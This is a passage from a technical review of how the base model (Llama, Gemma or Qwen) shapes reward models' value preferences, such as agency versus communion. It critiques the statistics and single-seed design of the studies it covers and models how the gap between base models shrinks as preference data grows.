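The 2026 paper starts from a result of the 2025 all-token study. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom". Psychologists describe this as a contrast between communion, which covers relationships with others (love, family, friendship), and agency, which covers the pursuit of individual goals (freedom, success,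 ability). A published dictionary of words exists for each.

Christian and colleagues had the same ten public reward models score dictionary words as answers to 54 questions. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. Each half combined three adjectives, such as "best" and "greatest", with three endings, such as "ever" and "in the world" and three ways of requesting a single word. For each model and question, the researchers took the median rank of the agency words and of the communion words.

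When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If the ranks are normally distributed, a random result from the higher group ranks above one from the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

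The reversal is a useful check because it rules out explanations unrelated to values. A reward model might score agency words highly whatever the question, perhaps because they are common in English. We can remove such effects by taking three differences: agency minus communion, Llama minus Gemma, and "best" questions minus "worst" ones. The paper's main test, a three-way interaction, corresponds to this triple difference and gives p < 0.001.

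The same check weakens some of the paper's other findings. The researchers repeated the survey with a dictionary of five moral foundations. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. For the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed, while the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction. Ranking authority words higher as both the best and the worst thing is not evidence that a model values authority.

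The Llama-based models' preference for agency is also only relative to the Gemma-based models, because both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33. Christian and colleagues expect the difference to appear in policies that developers train with these models, but they trained no policies to test this.

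As in the 2025 study, some of the p-values are too small for a sample of ten models. The permutation tests for the moral foundations give values below 0.001, which shuffling whole models could not produce, so the tests must have shuffled something smaller, such as results for individual questions. But one model's answers to 27 paraphrases are far from independent. The main test is less affected by this because its statistical model groups the results by reward model.

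### The same split in the base models

If reward models inherit the difference, it should exist before preference training. Christian and colleagues took 82 nouns from the dictionary that are single tokens in both vocabularies and ranked them by the probability that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assign to them as answers to the 54 questions. They found the same pattern, including the reversal for the worst thing, in the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions (p < 0.001 for both).

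They also compared the language models over the whole vocabulary, by treating the difference between two models as a reward. The section on policies gave a formula for the policy that results from optimising a starting policy for a reward r. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + C(x).$$

This is the reward that would turn language model 1 into language model 2. For a single prompt, the log ratio alone is enough to rank the tokens.

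In practice, the log ratio is dominated by tokens that neither model would ever produce. Suppose one model gives a scrap of computer code a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a billion. The log ratio is 6.9. If "Freedom" has a probability of 10% in the first model and 50% in the second, its log ratio is only 1.6. The researchers therefore multiply the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, p and q. They call the result the mixture-weighted log ratio (MWLR):

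$$\mathrm{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

In the example, "Freedom" now scores 0.48 and the scrap of code about 0.000000003. Swapping the two models reverses the sign of every score, so MWLR is a signed measure.

The researchers tested whether MWLR can find a known difference by training Gemma 2 2B on 360 examples until it answered questions about the best thing with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" or "duty". They compared it with the original Gemma on nine questions they had held back, using eight candidate measures. Four of these, including MWLR, ranked all ten planted words in their top ten. When the prompt format differed from the one in training, MWLR and a version weighted only by the second model's probability did equally well, and the researchers chose MWLR because it is symmetric. The main text overstates this result by describing MWLR as better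 than all the alternatives. The test was also easy, because the training had completely changed the model's answers.

In a comparison of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, where a positive MWLR favours Llama, "Freedom" had the highest MWLR of any token, at 0.50. "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39, and only a formatting mark for bold text was lower. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion.

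The gap tended to grow with model size, which Christian and colleagues interpreted as the effect getting stronger. The gap could also grow because larger models are more certain of one answer, since MWLR gives more weight to probable tokens. The 21 comparisons involve only ten language models and one question, and the two words came from the earlier study.

These results predict the direction of the difference before any preference training, which makes the reward model experiments more convincing. If seed noise alone separated two reward models, the difference would have the predicted sign only half the time.

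### Training runs with identical settings

Next, the researchers trained reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained both on the same preference data for two passes, with the same loss, learning rate and batch size. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The Skywork dataset has about 77,000 comparisons. The other datasets were samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a larger collection called Unified Feedback. Every 1,000 steps, the researchers saved each model and ranked its whole vocabulary.

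On Skywork, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the first checkpoint. It narrowed over the first four checkpoints, but some of it remained when training ended at step 9,578. Among the words that moved most, both models' initial leanings weakened. The Gemma-based model raised "choice" and lowered "neighbors" and "volunteers", and the Llama-based model raised "marriages" and "families" and lowered "accuracy".

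Christian and colleagues then compared the finished models across datasets, along with reward models based on Qwen2.5 3B and some that another group had trained:

| Base models | Preference data | Gap between agency and communion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | Skywork, 77,000 | Narrowed early, then stayed open |
| Llama and Gemma | Unified Feedback, 13,000 to 53,000 | Open, but more data helped |
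| Llama and Gemma | Unified Feedback, 106,000 | Mitigated |
| Llama and Qwen | Skywork, 77,000 | Did not narrow, and perhaps widened |
| Llama and Qwen | Unified Feedback, 106,000 | Open |
| Llama and Gemma, regularised | More than 630,000, mixed sources | Large |

The paper estimates that mitigating the Llama–Gemma difference takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Qwen-based models were even more biased towards communion than Gemma-based ones, and none of the amounts of data tested closed their gap with Llama.

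The regularised models in the last row had by far the most data, but their training method may have preserved the gap. It keeps the base model's original output layer and penalises the reward model for losing its ability to generate text, which could also protect the base model's preferences. Three of the ten public models in the survey are of this type, so the evidence in the last row also partly overlaps with the survey.

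The runs on less data also trained for fewer steps. With two passes and 16 comparisons per step, the run on 13,000 comparisons lasted about 1,600 steps and the run on 27,000 about 3,400. Both ended before the step at which the gap stopped narrowing in the Skywork run. Their larger gaps may come partly from short training, and more passes through the small datasets would test this.

LoRA may also matter, since it limits how a reward model can change. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that opinions in the training data affected language models more when training all the weights than when using LoRA. If the same is true of reward models, training all the weights might close the Llama–Gemma gap with less data.

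### One run per combination

The paper says that the runs used fixed random seeds "to ensure reproducibility". A fixed seed lets other people get the same numbers again, but it doesn't show that the effect would reappear with a different seed. The paper reports only one run for each combination of base model and dataset, so we don't know how much reward models trained from the same base would vary between seeds. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap left on Skywork is noise, and the smaller gap at 106,000 comparisons could also be partly luck.

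The runs on different datasets only partly substitute for repeated seeds. If the fixed seed also set the score layer, every Llama-based run started with the same random weights in that layer, and any tilt towards agency in those weights could have appeared at every data size.

Christian and colleagues argue that their finding reflects more than arbitrary differences between random seeds, because it holds across model sizes and minor versions. The public reward models range from 2 to 27 billion parameters and include three Llama versions. They come from separate training runs, presumably with different seeds, so their agreement is good evidence that the direction of the difference is reproducible. This evidence is weaker than ten independent repeats would provide, because eight of the models come from three developers. The size of the seed noise in the controlled runs is still unknown, and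 it can't be estimated from the survey because the public models also differ in data, size and training method.

The choice of dimension is another problem, because the researchers settled on agency and communion after seeing "Love" and "Freedom" at the top of rankings from these same ten models. Anyone who checks twenty unrelated dimensions should expect about one to separate two families at the 5% level by chance. Measuring the chosen dimension again on the same models is not an independent test, even with new questions. The new training runs are a better test because the researchers had a prediction before training the models.

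In response to the objection that one question might be unrepresentative, the paper reports that the result held for all 54 variants taken together. But the variants differ only in wording, and all ask for the best or the worst thing. The paper's charts of the training runs also use just one question, about the greatest thing ever, so they lack the reversal check that was one of the survey's strengths.

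They also concede that single words are a narrow test, but they reply that the 2025 study saw the same qualitative patterns when it used a search technique from jailbreaking research to find high-scoring answers of two tokens, nine tokens and other lengths. They call this preliminary evidence. Developers use reward models to score paragraphs that a chatbot would write, which are still very different from a nine-token answer found by a search algorithm.

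Three checkpoints also give little evidence about how much base models differ in general, and the researchers agree that surveying many more would be valuable.

### How much signed scores vary between seeds

Liu and colleagues provide some of the seed measurements that are missing from the reward model runs. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on answers to opinion survey questions where the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, chose different options. They varied the share of Democratic answers in the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Their agreement score is

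$$\frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2},$$

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave the first and the second group's majority answer. A score of 0.5 is neutral, so subtracting 0.5 gives a signed measure.

For the questions on party, they repeated all the training with three seeds, which set the data order, the initial LoRA weights and the sampling during reinforcement learning. They calculated the standard deviation over seeds for each of the eleven training mixtures and combined these into one figure for each base model and training method. The figures ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, and the table gives some of them. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

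| Base model | Supervised fine-tuning only | Then DPO | Then reinforcement learning and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.023 | 0.056 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.018 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.076 |

With one run per base model, a difference in agreement score would have to exceed about 0.03 to be distinguishable from noise at the smallest of these noise levels, and about 0.21 at the largest. These figures don't translate into word ranks, so they can't be used to tell whether the Llama–Gemma gap in reward models is larger than noise. They do show that the noise in a value measure can differ by a factor of several between base models trained in the same way.

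Liu and colleagues also listed the answer options in reverse order, and in most cases this reversed the direction of the training data's effect on the agreement score. The models had apparently learned to prefer certain option numbers as well as certain opinions. Averaging over seeds doesn't remove an error like this, because it has the same direction in every run. Varying the question format can expose it, just as asking for the worst thing exposed the doubtful results on moral foundations.

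In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) also studied language models, with a design closer to the ideal one. They trained OLMo 7B and T5 11B on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds for each combination, and measured 32 cognitive biases. To measure anchoring, for example, they compared a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers when the question first mentioned an irrelevant figure. Scores run from −1 to 1, and positive scores indicate the bias that people typically show.

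For some biases, one seed gave a score near zero and another a much higher one, so relying on a single seed could be misleading. Scores averaged over three seeds correlated with those of the developers' own fine-tuned versions of OLMo (0.49) and T5 (0.59). These correlations leave most of the variation between biases unexplained, though the researchers call them strong.

In the same experiment, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space. The average distance was 1.327 between models with different base models and 1.183 between models with the same one, so sharing a base model reduced the distance by only about a tenth. The remaining distance includes the effect of the instruction data as well as the seeds. Two signed scores, for the certainty effect and one form of belief bias, separated the base models more clearly. On each, most OLMo-based models stayed negative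 and most T5-based models stayed positive, whichever dataset they were trained on. Itzhak and colleagues chose these two biases because the original models differed on them, so the comparison tests whether a known difference persists with new data and new seeds.

A third study of language models also points to the influence of the starting point. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked models what a person would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and estimated how much weight the models gave to being informative and to being kind. They tracked eight training runs that combined two base models, two preference datasets and two training methods. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the base model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the method. This early change followed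 by a lasting difference resembles the Skywork run.

The pretraining seed can also shift signed measures. Sellam and colleagues measured the correlation between a model's gender bias for each occupation and the actual share of women in it. Across their 25 pretraining runs of BERT, this correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, while task accuracy varied by only about a point. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) reports that the bias scores of individual professions correlated at only about 0.60 between pretraining runs with different seeds. A single Llama checkpoint and a single Gemma checkpoint could therefore differ on a value dimension by chance. This seems unlikely for agency and communion, because the difference appears at many sizes in both families. However, developers sometimes train small models to imitate larger ones,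 which would make the sizes less independent.

### How far the evidence goes

The direction of the Llama–Gemma difference is probably reproducible. The base models' probabilities predict it, and it appears both in public reward models from several developers and in newly trained ones. The size of the difference relative to seed noise is unknown. If the gap on Skywork is at least twice the standard deviation between seeds, about five runs from each base model would usually be enough to detect it. Christian and colleagues have published their training code, so the experiment needs only more computing time.

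The evidence for durability, defined earlier as not shrinking to zero as data grow, is weaker. The abstract by Christian and colleagues calls the effect "surprisingly durable", and it did survive a preference dataset of ordinary size, but about 100,000 comparisons were enough to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. The gap with Qwen is a better candidate for a durable effect, though it too rests on single runs. It might never close if the comparisons contain too little evidence about agency and communion.

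A signed measure also misses every difference outside its chosen dimension. Two reward models could have the same agency–communion score and still score long answers or admissions of uncertainty differently. Differences within the dimension can cancel. If Llama-based models rank "freedom" ten places higher than Gemma-based ones and "success" ten places lower, the average rank of agency words doesn't change.

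Even when the measure finds an effect, that effect may be a small part of the reward model's total dependence on its initialisation. In two groups of equal size, a Cohen's d of 0.4 means that group membership explains about 4% of the variance. Closing the agency–communion gap with more data would not show that the base model had stopped mattering. Comparing the between-base gap in score correlation on a broad set of responses, before and after adding the data, would show whether other differences remained.

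## How the measured difference changes as preference data grows

An experimenter can train several reward models from each of several base models on 13,000 comparisons, repeat the experiment with larger datasets, and plot the gap between reward models from different bases against the amount of data. The gap could fall to zero, level off above zero, or stay flat. If it falls to zero, enough preference data removes the effect of the base model.

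Each curve has a theory behind it, but a real curve will probably mix them, because the gap is an average over test items, and preference data may close it quickly on some items and never on others. The curve may also rise at first, because with very few comparisons the random score layer still determines much of each score, and this noise hides what the base models contribute.

### Evidence that outweighs the starting point

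In Bayesian statistics, a prior is what someone believes before seeing the data. Suppose two base models act like priors about how strongly people prefer short answers, with estimates m_A and m_B, and each prior carries as much weight as k comparisons. After n comparisons that bear on the question, with an average result of x̄, each estimate becomes (km + nx̄)/(k + n). Subtracting one from the other leaves

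$$(m_A - m_B)\,\frac{k}{k+n}.$$

If k is 1,000, an initial difference of 2 points shrinks to 1 point after 1,000 comparisons, 0.18 after 10,000 and 0.02 after 100,000. From then on, each doubling of the data halves it. The gap in score correlation is a variance, so it depends on the square of the difference and drops to about a quarter with each doubling. A signed measure and a correlation gap can therefore shrink at different rates in the same reward models.

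Only relevant comparisons count towards n. If one comparison in 1,000 provides evidence about length, a dataset of 100,000 contains 100 relevant ones, and the 2-point difference falls only to 1.8. If none do, the difference stays the same however large the dataset gets.

This formula is only an analogy, because reward model training doesn't follow it. A short training run can preserve more of the starting point than the formula implies, and a long one can preserve less.

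### Directions that the data never test

For linear models, we can work out exactly which part of the starting point survives. Training a reward model amounts to logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, points out. Suppose each response has two features, accuracy and humour, and its score is w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × humour. Let d be the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's. With a learning rate of η, one step of gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss changes the weights by

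$$\Delta w = \eta\,\big(1 - \sigma(w \cdot d)\big)\,d.$$

Every change to w is a multiple of d. If the two responses in every training pair are equally funny, the second entry of d is always zero, so w₂ keeps its starting value.

Suppose model A starts with weights (0, 0.5) on accuracy and humour, and model B starts with (0, −0.5). In every training pair, the responses are equally funny but one is more accurate by one unit, and judges choose it 80% of the time. The average change in w₁ is then η(0.8 − σ(w₁)), which reaches zero when w₁ is 1.39. The models end up at (1.39, 0.5) and (1.39, −0.5), so they make identical predictions on pairs like those in training. But when two responses differ only by one unit of humour, A predicts a 62% chance that the funnier one is preferred, and B predicts 38%. Training on more pairs of the same kind would not change this difference.

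Preference data can leave a direction untested even when both features vary. Suppose the more accurate response is always funnier too, by one unit each. The data then determine only the sum w₁ + w₂, which again has to reach 1.39. Model A ends at (0.44, 0.94) and model B at (0.94, 0.44). When one response is more accurate and the other is funnier, A scores the funnier one higher, while B scores the more accurate one higher. Real preference data can have the same problem if, for example, the more helpful answers are nearly always longer.

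Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, would remove such leftovers very slowly. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a typical decay setting of 0.01, 10,000 steps would shrink them by 0.1%. A more important limitation of the example is that a deep network's features change during training, so learning about accuracy may also alter how the model scores humour.

If the preference data doesn't test a direction, reward models that differ along it will still differ as the data grows, as with the Welsh answers in the section on noise. Differences that come from the base model widen the between-base gap, while those that come from the random score layer raise the noise floor.

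### When judges never disagree

In the example, w₁ stops at 1.39 because judges sometimes choose the less accurate response. If they never did, a larger w₁ would always reduce the loss, so w₁ would grow without bound. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that, for linear models in this situation, the direction of the weights converges to the one that separates the two classes by the widest margin. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) notes that this direction is the same for every starting point, provided the learning rate is small enough.

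The effect of the starting point fades very slowly, however. In the example with a learning rate of 1, w₁ is about 6.9 after 1,000 steps and 13.8 after a million. The humour weights are still 0.5 and −0.5, so their size relative to w₁ has fallen only from 7% to 4%. Suppose one response is funnier by one unit and the other is more accurate by 0.05. Model A scores the funnier response higher after 1,000 steps and the more accurate one higher after a million, while model B scores the more accurate one higher throughout. If the responses differ only in humour, the two models rank them in opposite orders however long training continues.

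The theorem describes longer training on a fixed dataset, so it doesn't predict the effect of adding comparisons. It also requires a model that can rank every training pair correctly. Human labels contradict each other too often for a simple model to do this, though a large network might by memorising them over many passes. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes similar guarantees for some deep networks, but cautions that results about the limit of training may not explain training in practice, where the starting point may matter.

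### Different features, different limits

Base models may also differ in what their hidden states represent. As an invented example, suppose people care equally about accuracy and tone, which vary independently, and Llama's hidden states represent both while Gemma's represent only accuracy. A developer freezes both networks and trains only the score layers. With unlimited data, the Llama-based scores equal accuracy plus tone, and the Gemma-based scores are a multiple of accuracy. Their correlation is 1/√2, or 0.71, while two models from the same base have a correlation of 1. As more comparisons are added, the gap between these correlations levels off at 0.29, even on test items just like the training data.

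Most developers train the rest of the network too, so a Gemma-based model could learn to represent tone if tone helps predict the preferences in the data. LoRA limits how much the features can change, and the penalty may do the same in the regularised models that kept a large agency–communion gap. Christian and colleagues say more targeted experiments are needed to establish whether the penalty was responsible for the remaining gap. One such experiment would train the same base models on the same data with frozen features, with LoRA, and with all weights trainable.

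Held-out loss can help distinguish the two kinds of floor. A model that lacks a useful feature will usually predict preferences less well, even on familiar pairs, whereas a leftover from initialisation in an untested direction does not affect the loss on those pairs.

Accuracy is a weaker guide to how much a reward model depends on its initialisation. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, found no significant difference between starting from pretrained and instruction-tuned models, but Ahrabian and colleagues found a ten-point difference between the raw and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Models with equal accuracy may also be wrong about different pairs.

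### Coverage and amount

Preference comparisons reduce the measured difference between reward models if they test what the base models disagree about, except where a model cannot represent a feature at all. A thousand of these comparisons can reduce the difference more than a million that test only what the base models agree about.

Liu and colleagues divided survey questions into two sets and trained language models on reworded versions of only one set. On the questions that the training covered, the models adopted the majority opinion in the data and exaggerated it. On the other questions, the models' opinions moved in the same direction but less far, and they levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the answers.

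*WorldPM* (2025), a study of how preference models improve with scale, found that the benefit of more data depends on the test. Models got steadily better at spotting deceptive answers as data and model size grew. Only larger models improved on questions with definite answers, and there was no trend on subjective preferences. The study measured performance and did not directly measure the gap between base models, but its results suggest that this gap could behave differently for subjective preferences than for factual questions.

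The source of the data matters too. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained reward models on nearly all the popular public preference datasets, separately and combined, and none did better than a model trained on its own curated mixture. It concludes that accumulating more pairs is not enough. Malik and colleagues found that using only part of either of their two datasets made reward models worse, while combining both in full helped. The two findings are consistent if the second dataset added new kinds of comparison.

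*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on how much M comparisons can improve a policy. The limit depends on M only through the product pM, where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, so halving p has the same effect on the limit as halving M. The experiment increased M from 600 comparisons on two prompts to 300,000 on 1,000 prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt throughout. The results therefore don't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more prompts.

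To separate these effects, an experimenter could start with 50,000 general comparisons and extend them in two ways. One version adds another 50,000 general comparisons, and the other adds 1,000 pairs chosen because the base models disagree about them. If only the 1,000 chosen pairs eliminate the measured difference, it had persisted because of poor coverage.

### Fitting a floor

To estimate where the gap is heading, an experimenter can fit a power law with a floor:

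$$\text{gap}(n) = c + a\,n^{-b}.$$

Here c is the floor, and each doubling of n multiplies the part above the floor by the same fraction, 2^(−b). The gap falls to zero if c is zero and stays flat if a is zero. Below are two invented curves, where d is the number of doublings from 13,000 comparisons:

| d | Comparisons | No floor: 0.24 × 0.80^d | Floor of 0.06: 0.06 + 0.18 × 0.70^d |
|---|---|---|---|
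| 0 | 13,000 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 1 | 26,000 | 0.192 | 0.186 |
| 2 | 52,000 | 0.154 | 0.148 |
| 3 | 104,000 | 0.123 | 0.122 |
| 6 | 832,000 | 0.063 | 0.081 |
| 10 | 13.3 million | 0.026 | 0.065 |

Up to 104,000 comparisons, the curves differ by at most 0.006. Another curve without a floor, 0.237 × 0.797^d, comes within about 0.003 of the right-hand column at all four sizes. Telling the curves apart would require a standard error of about 0.002 at each size. For comparison, a correlation of 0.70 measured on 3,000 test items has a sampling error of about 0.009. Using the same items at every size cancels some of this error, but variation between seeds adds more.

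The opposite mistake, inferring a permanent effect where there is none, is also possible. Suppose half of a gap of 0.24 concerns common topics and halves with each doubling of the data, while the other half concerns rare topics and falls by only 5% each time. The total at the first four sizes is 0.240, 0.174, 0.138 and 0.118. Fitting a power law with a floor to these numbers gives a floor of about 0.09, but the true gap falls to 0.072 after ten doublings and continues towards zero. Leaving out the floor would instead underestimate the remaining gap. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proves that when several power laws with different exponents add up, a single power law without a floor, fitted to smaller sizes, predicts too low a value at larger ones.

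The choice of formula is also uncertain. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) reports that a power law with a floor often fits learning curves well, but in what is probably the largest study, two other formulas did better when there were enough points to fit. Aouad and colleagues compared formulas for the best improvement that their reward models could produce. For the smallest model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant even though the amount of data varied 500-fold.

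A formula that fits the data well can still give impossible values beyond it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the accuracy of preference models rises by 0.015 times the logarithm of the dataset size, or about one percentage point per doubling if the logarithm is natural. The same formula gives a model with 100 billion parameters an accuracy of 100% at about ten trillion comparisons, even though people would still disagree about the labels.

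The fitting method can also affect the result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) explains that when several sets of parameters fit equally well, the result depends on which one the optimiser returns. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed papers on scaling laws and found that over half gave few or no details of how they fitted their curves.

The experimenter can follow *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) in using a Huber loss, which gives less weight to points far from the curve, and in comparing the power law with an exponential formula. For the between-base gap, the fit should allow c to be negative. If the program forces c to be zero or more, noise can push the estimate above zero but not below it, so the average estimate will be positive even when there is no floor. The experimenter should also leave out the largest data size and check how well a fit to the other sizes predicts it. Repeating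 the fit on resampled base models, runs and test items gives a confidence interval for c. If that interval includes zero, the experimenter can still report the gap at the largest size and how fast it was falling.

### Controls for an experiment on data size

A larger dataset usually means more training steps, as it did in Christian and colleagues' runs. In Aouad and colleagues' experiment, each step used 600 comparisons and training made one pass, so the number of steps ranged from one to 500. To separate the effect of steps from that of data, the experimenter should run the experiment both with equal passes through each dataset and with equal steps. Matching the steps in two passes through 104,000 comparisons takes 16 passes through 13,000, which may lead the model to memorise labels, so held-out loss is worth recording too. If the gap depends on the number of steps and hardly at all on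 the number of distinct comparisons, it closes because of longer training rather than new data.

The learning-rate schedule also has to be comparable across runs. Many recipes raise the learning rate briefly and then lower it towards zero. Lowering the rate steadily to zero can move the weights about half as far as holding it at the same peak for the same number of steps. Batch size also affects how far the weights move, because it sets the number of steps in each pass through the data. The final *Skywork-Reward-V2* models were trained with batches of 10,240 comparisons, and at that size one pass through 13,000 comparisons would take one or two steps.

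Any one subset of 13,000 comparisons may be unusual, so the experimenter should draw several subsets of each size and train every base model on each subset. A pool of 104,000 comparisons provides eight separate subsets of 13,000, but only two of 52,000 and one of 104,000. The experimenter therefore can't measure the variation between subsets at the largest size unless the pool is bigger than that.

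Each dataset size needs its own same-base pairs, because seed noise changes with the amount of data and can by itself make a cross-base comparison misleading (see the section on noise). Accuracy also changes with the amount of data, and that alone affects how often models agree, so score correlation is a better measure for the curve than agreement rate.

The test set should include items that resemble the training data and items that don't, with a separate curve for each. If the gap vanishes on the familiar items but levels off above zero on the unfamiliar ones, the likely cause is directions that the training data doesn't test. If it levels off above zero on both, that would suggest the base models supply different features.

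### Checkpoints and separate runs

Plotting the difference between models saved at intervals during training takes little compute, but the curve shows the effect of training progress rather than the effect of adding data. A model saved halfway through has normally been trained at a higher learning rate than a finished model that had half as much data. The curve also continues during a second pass, when the model sees no new comparisons.

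The two kinds of curve coincide in one case, when training makes a single pass at a constant learning rate. A checkpoint after 50,000 comparisons is then the same model that a separate run on those 50,000 would produce, apart from hardware randomness. Successive checkpoints still share their seed and data order, so one unlucky run can shift the whole curve.

In Christian and colleagues' run on 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma stopped narrowing after about 4,000 steps, or some 64,000 comparisons. Training was still on its first pass through the data, so a lack of new comparisons can't be the cause. The cause could be a falling learning rate or a real limit on how far more data can narrow the gap. Their separate runs on another dataset suggest that the gap continues to shrink up to 106,000 comparisons.

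Christian and colleagues cite Murthy and colleagues as finding the same pattern in language models, with gaps between base models that were largest at the start and narrowed without closing. Murthy and colleagues describe the result slightly differently, saying that after the large early shifts, the choice of feedback data changed each base model's path without making the models converge.

Murthy and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In all combinations of dataset and training method, the Qwen-based policies put more weight on being informative and less on how they would come across. The parameter φ describes the balance between information and kindness that a speaker wants to project, where 1 means information only. With DPO, φ rose almost to 1 in the Qwen-based policies and stayed lower in the Llama-based ones. The only convergence was in φ with PPO, where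 all four combinations of base model and dataset ended near 0.7. The PPO runs all used the same reward model, which may explain why they converged.

This curve comes from checkpoints of one training run per combination. Its error bars show the uncertainty in estimating these weights from a policy's answers, averaged over three ways of framing the questions, not the variation between training runs. The curve also begins after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which Murthy and colleagues say may have reduced the differences between base models. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning generally establishes the values of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The starting point whose influence persists through preference training may therefore depend a lot on fine-tuning as well as pretraining.

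Policies are a poor guide to reward models because the KL penalty ties each policy to its own starting point, and a reward model trained in the standard way has no such penalty. By the formula in the section on policies, training multiplies a policy's starting probabilities by e^(r/β). Suppose one policy starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a blunt answer over a kind one, and another starts with even odds. If the same scores triple the odds in both, they become 12 to 1 and 3 to 1. The first policy's odds are still four times the second's, and even unlimited data about r would not change that ratio.

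The same distinction explains a result from Liu and colleagues. They gave eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B different political leanings and then trained them further on new mixtures of opinions. DPO on an evenly balanced mixture left the copies' leanings almost unchanged, while a second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture made all eleven neutral. DPO in its usual form scores an answer by how much its probability has changed since training began. All these scores start at zero, which is already the best fit to evenly split labels, so DPO has nothing to learn from them. An ordinary reward model would have to learn to give both answers the same score to fit those labels, whatever its initial leaning.

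No published experiment appears to combine several base models, several amounts of preference data and repeated seeds:

| Study | What it trained | Amount of data | Base models | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Reward models | 13,000 to 106,000 | Llama, Gemma, Qwen | One |
| Aouad and colleagues | Reward models | 600 to 300,000 | Three sizes of Qwen3 | One |
| Murthy and colleagues | Policies | Checkpoints in one pass | Llama, Qwen | One |
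| Liu and colleagues | Language models | Varied the mixture only | Llama, Qwen, OLMo | Three, for one attribute |
| Itzhak and colleagues | Language models | Fixed | OLMo, T5 | Three |

Adding seeds to Christian and colleagues' experiment would be the simplest way to fill the gap. Three base models, four data sizes and five seeds make 60 runs, which would need about as much computing as 28 runs at the largest size. Their larger dataset contains about 850,000 comparisons, enough for three more doublings. Fifteen runs on all of it would need roughly four times as much computing as the other 60 combined, but at that size the two invented curves differ by 0.018 instead of 0.006.
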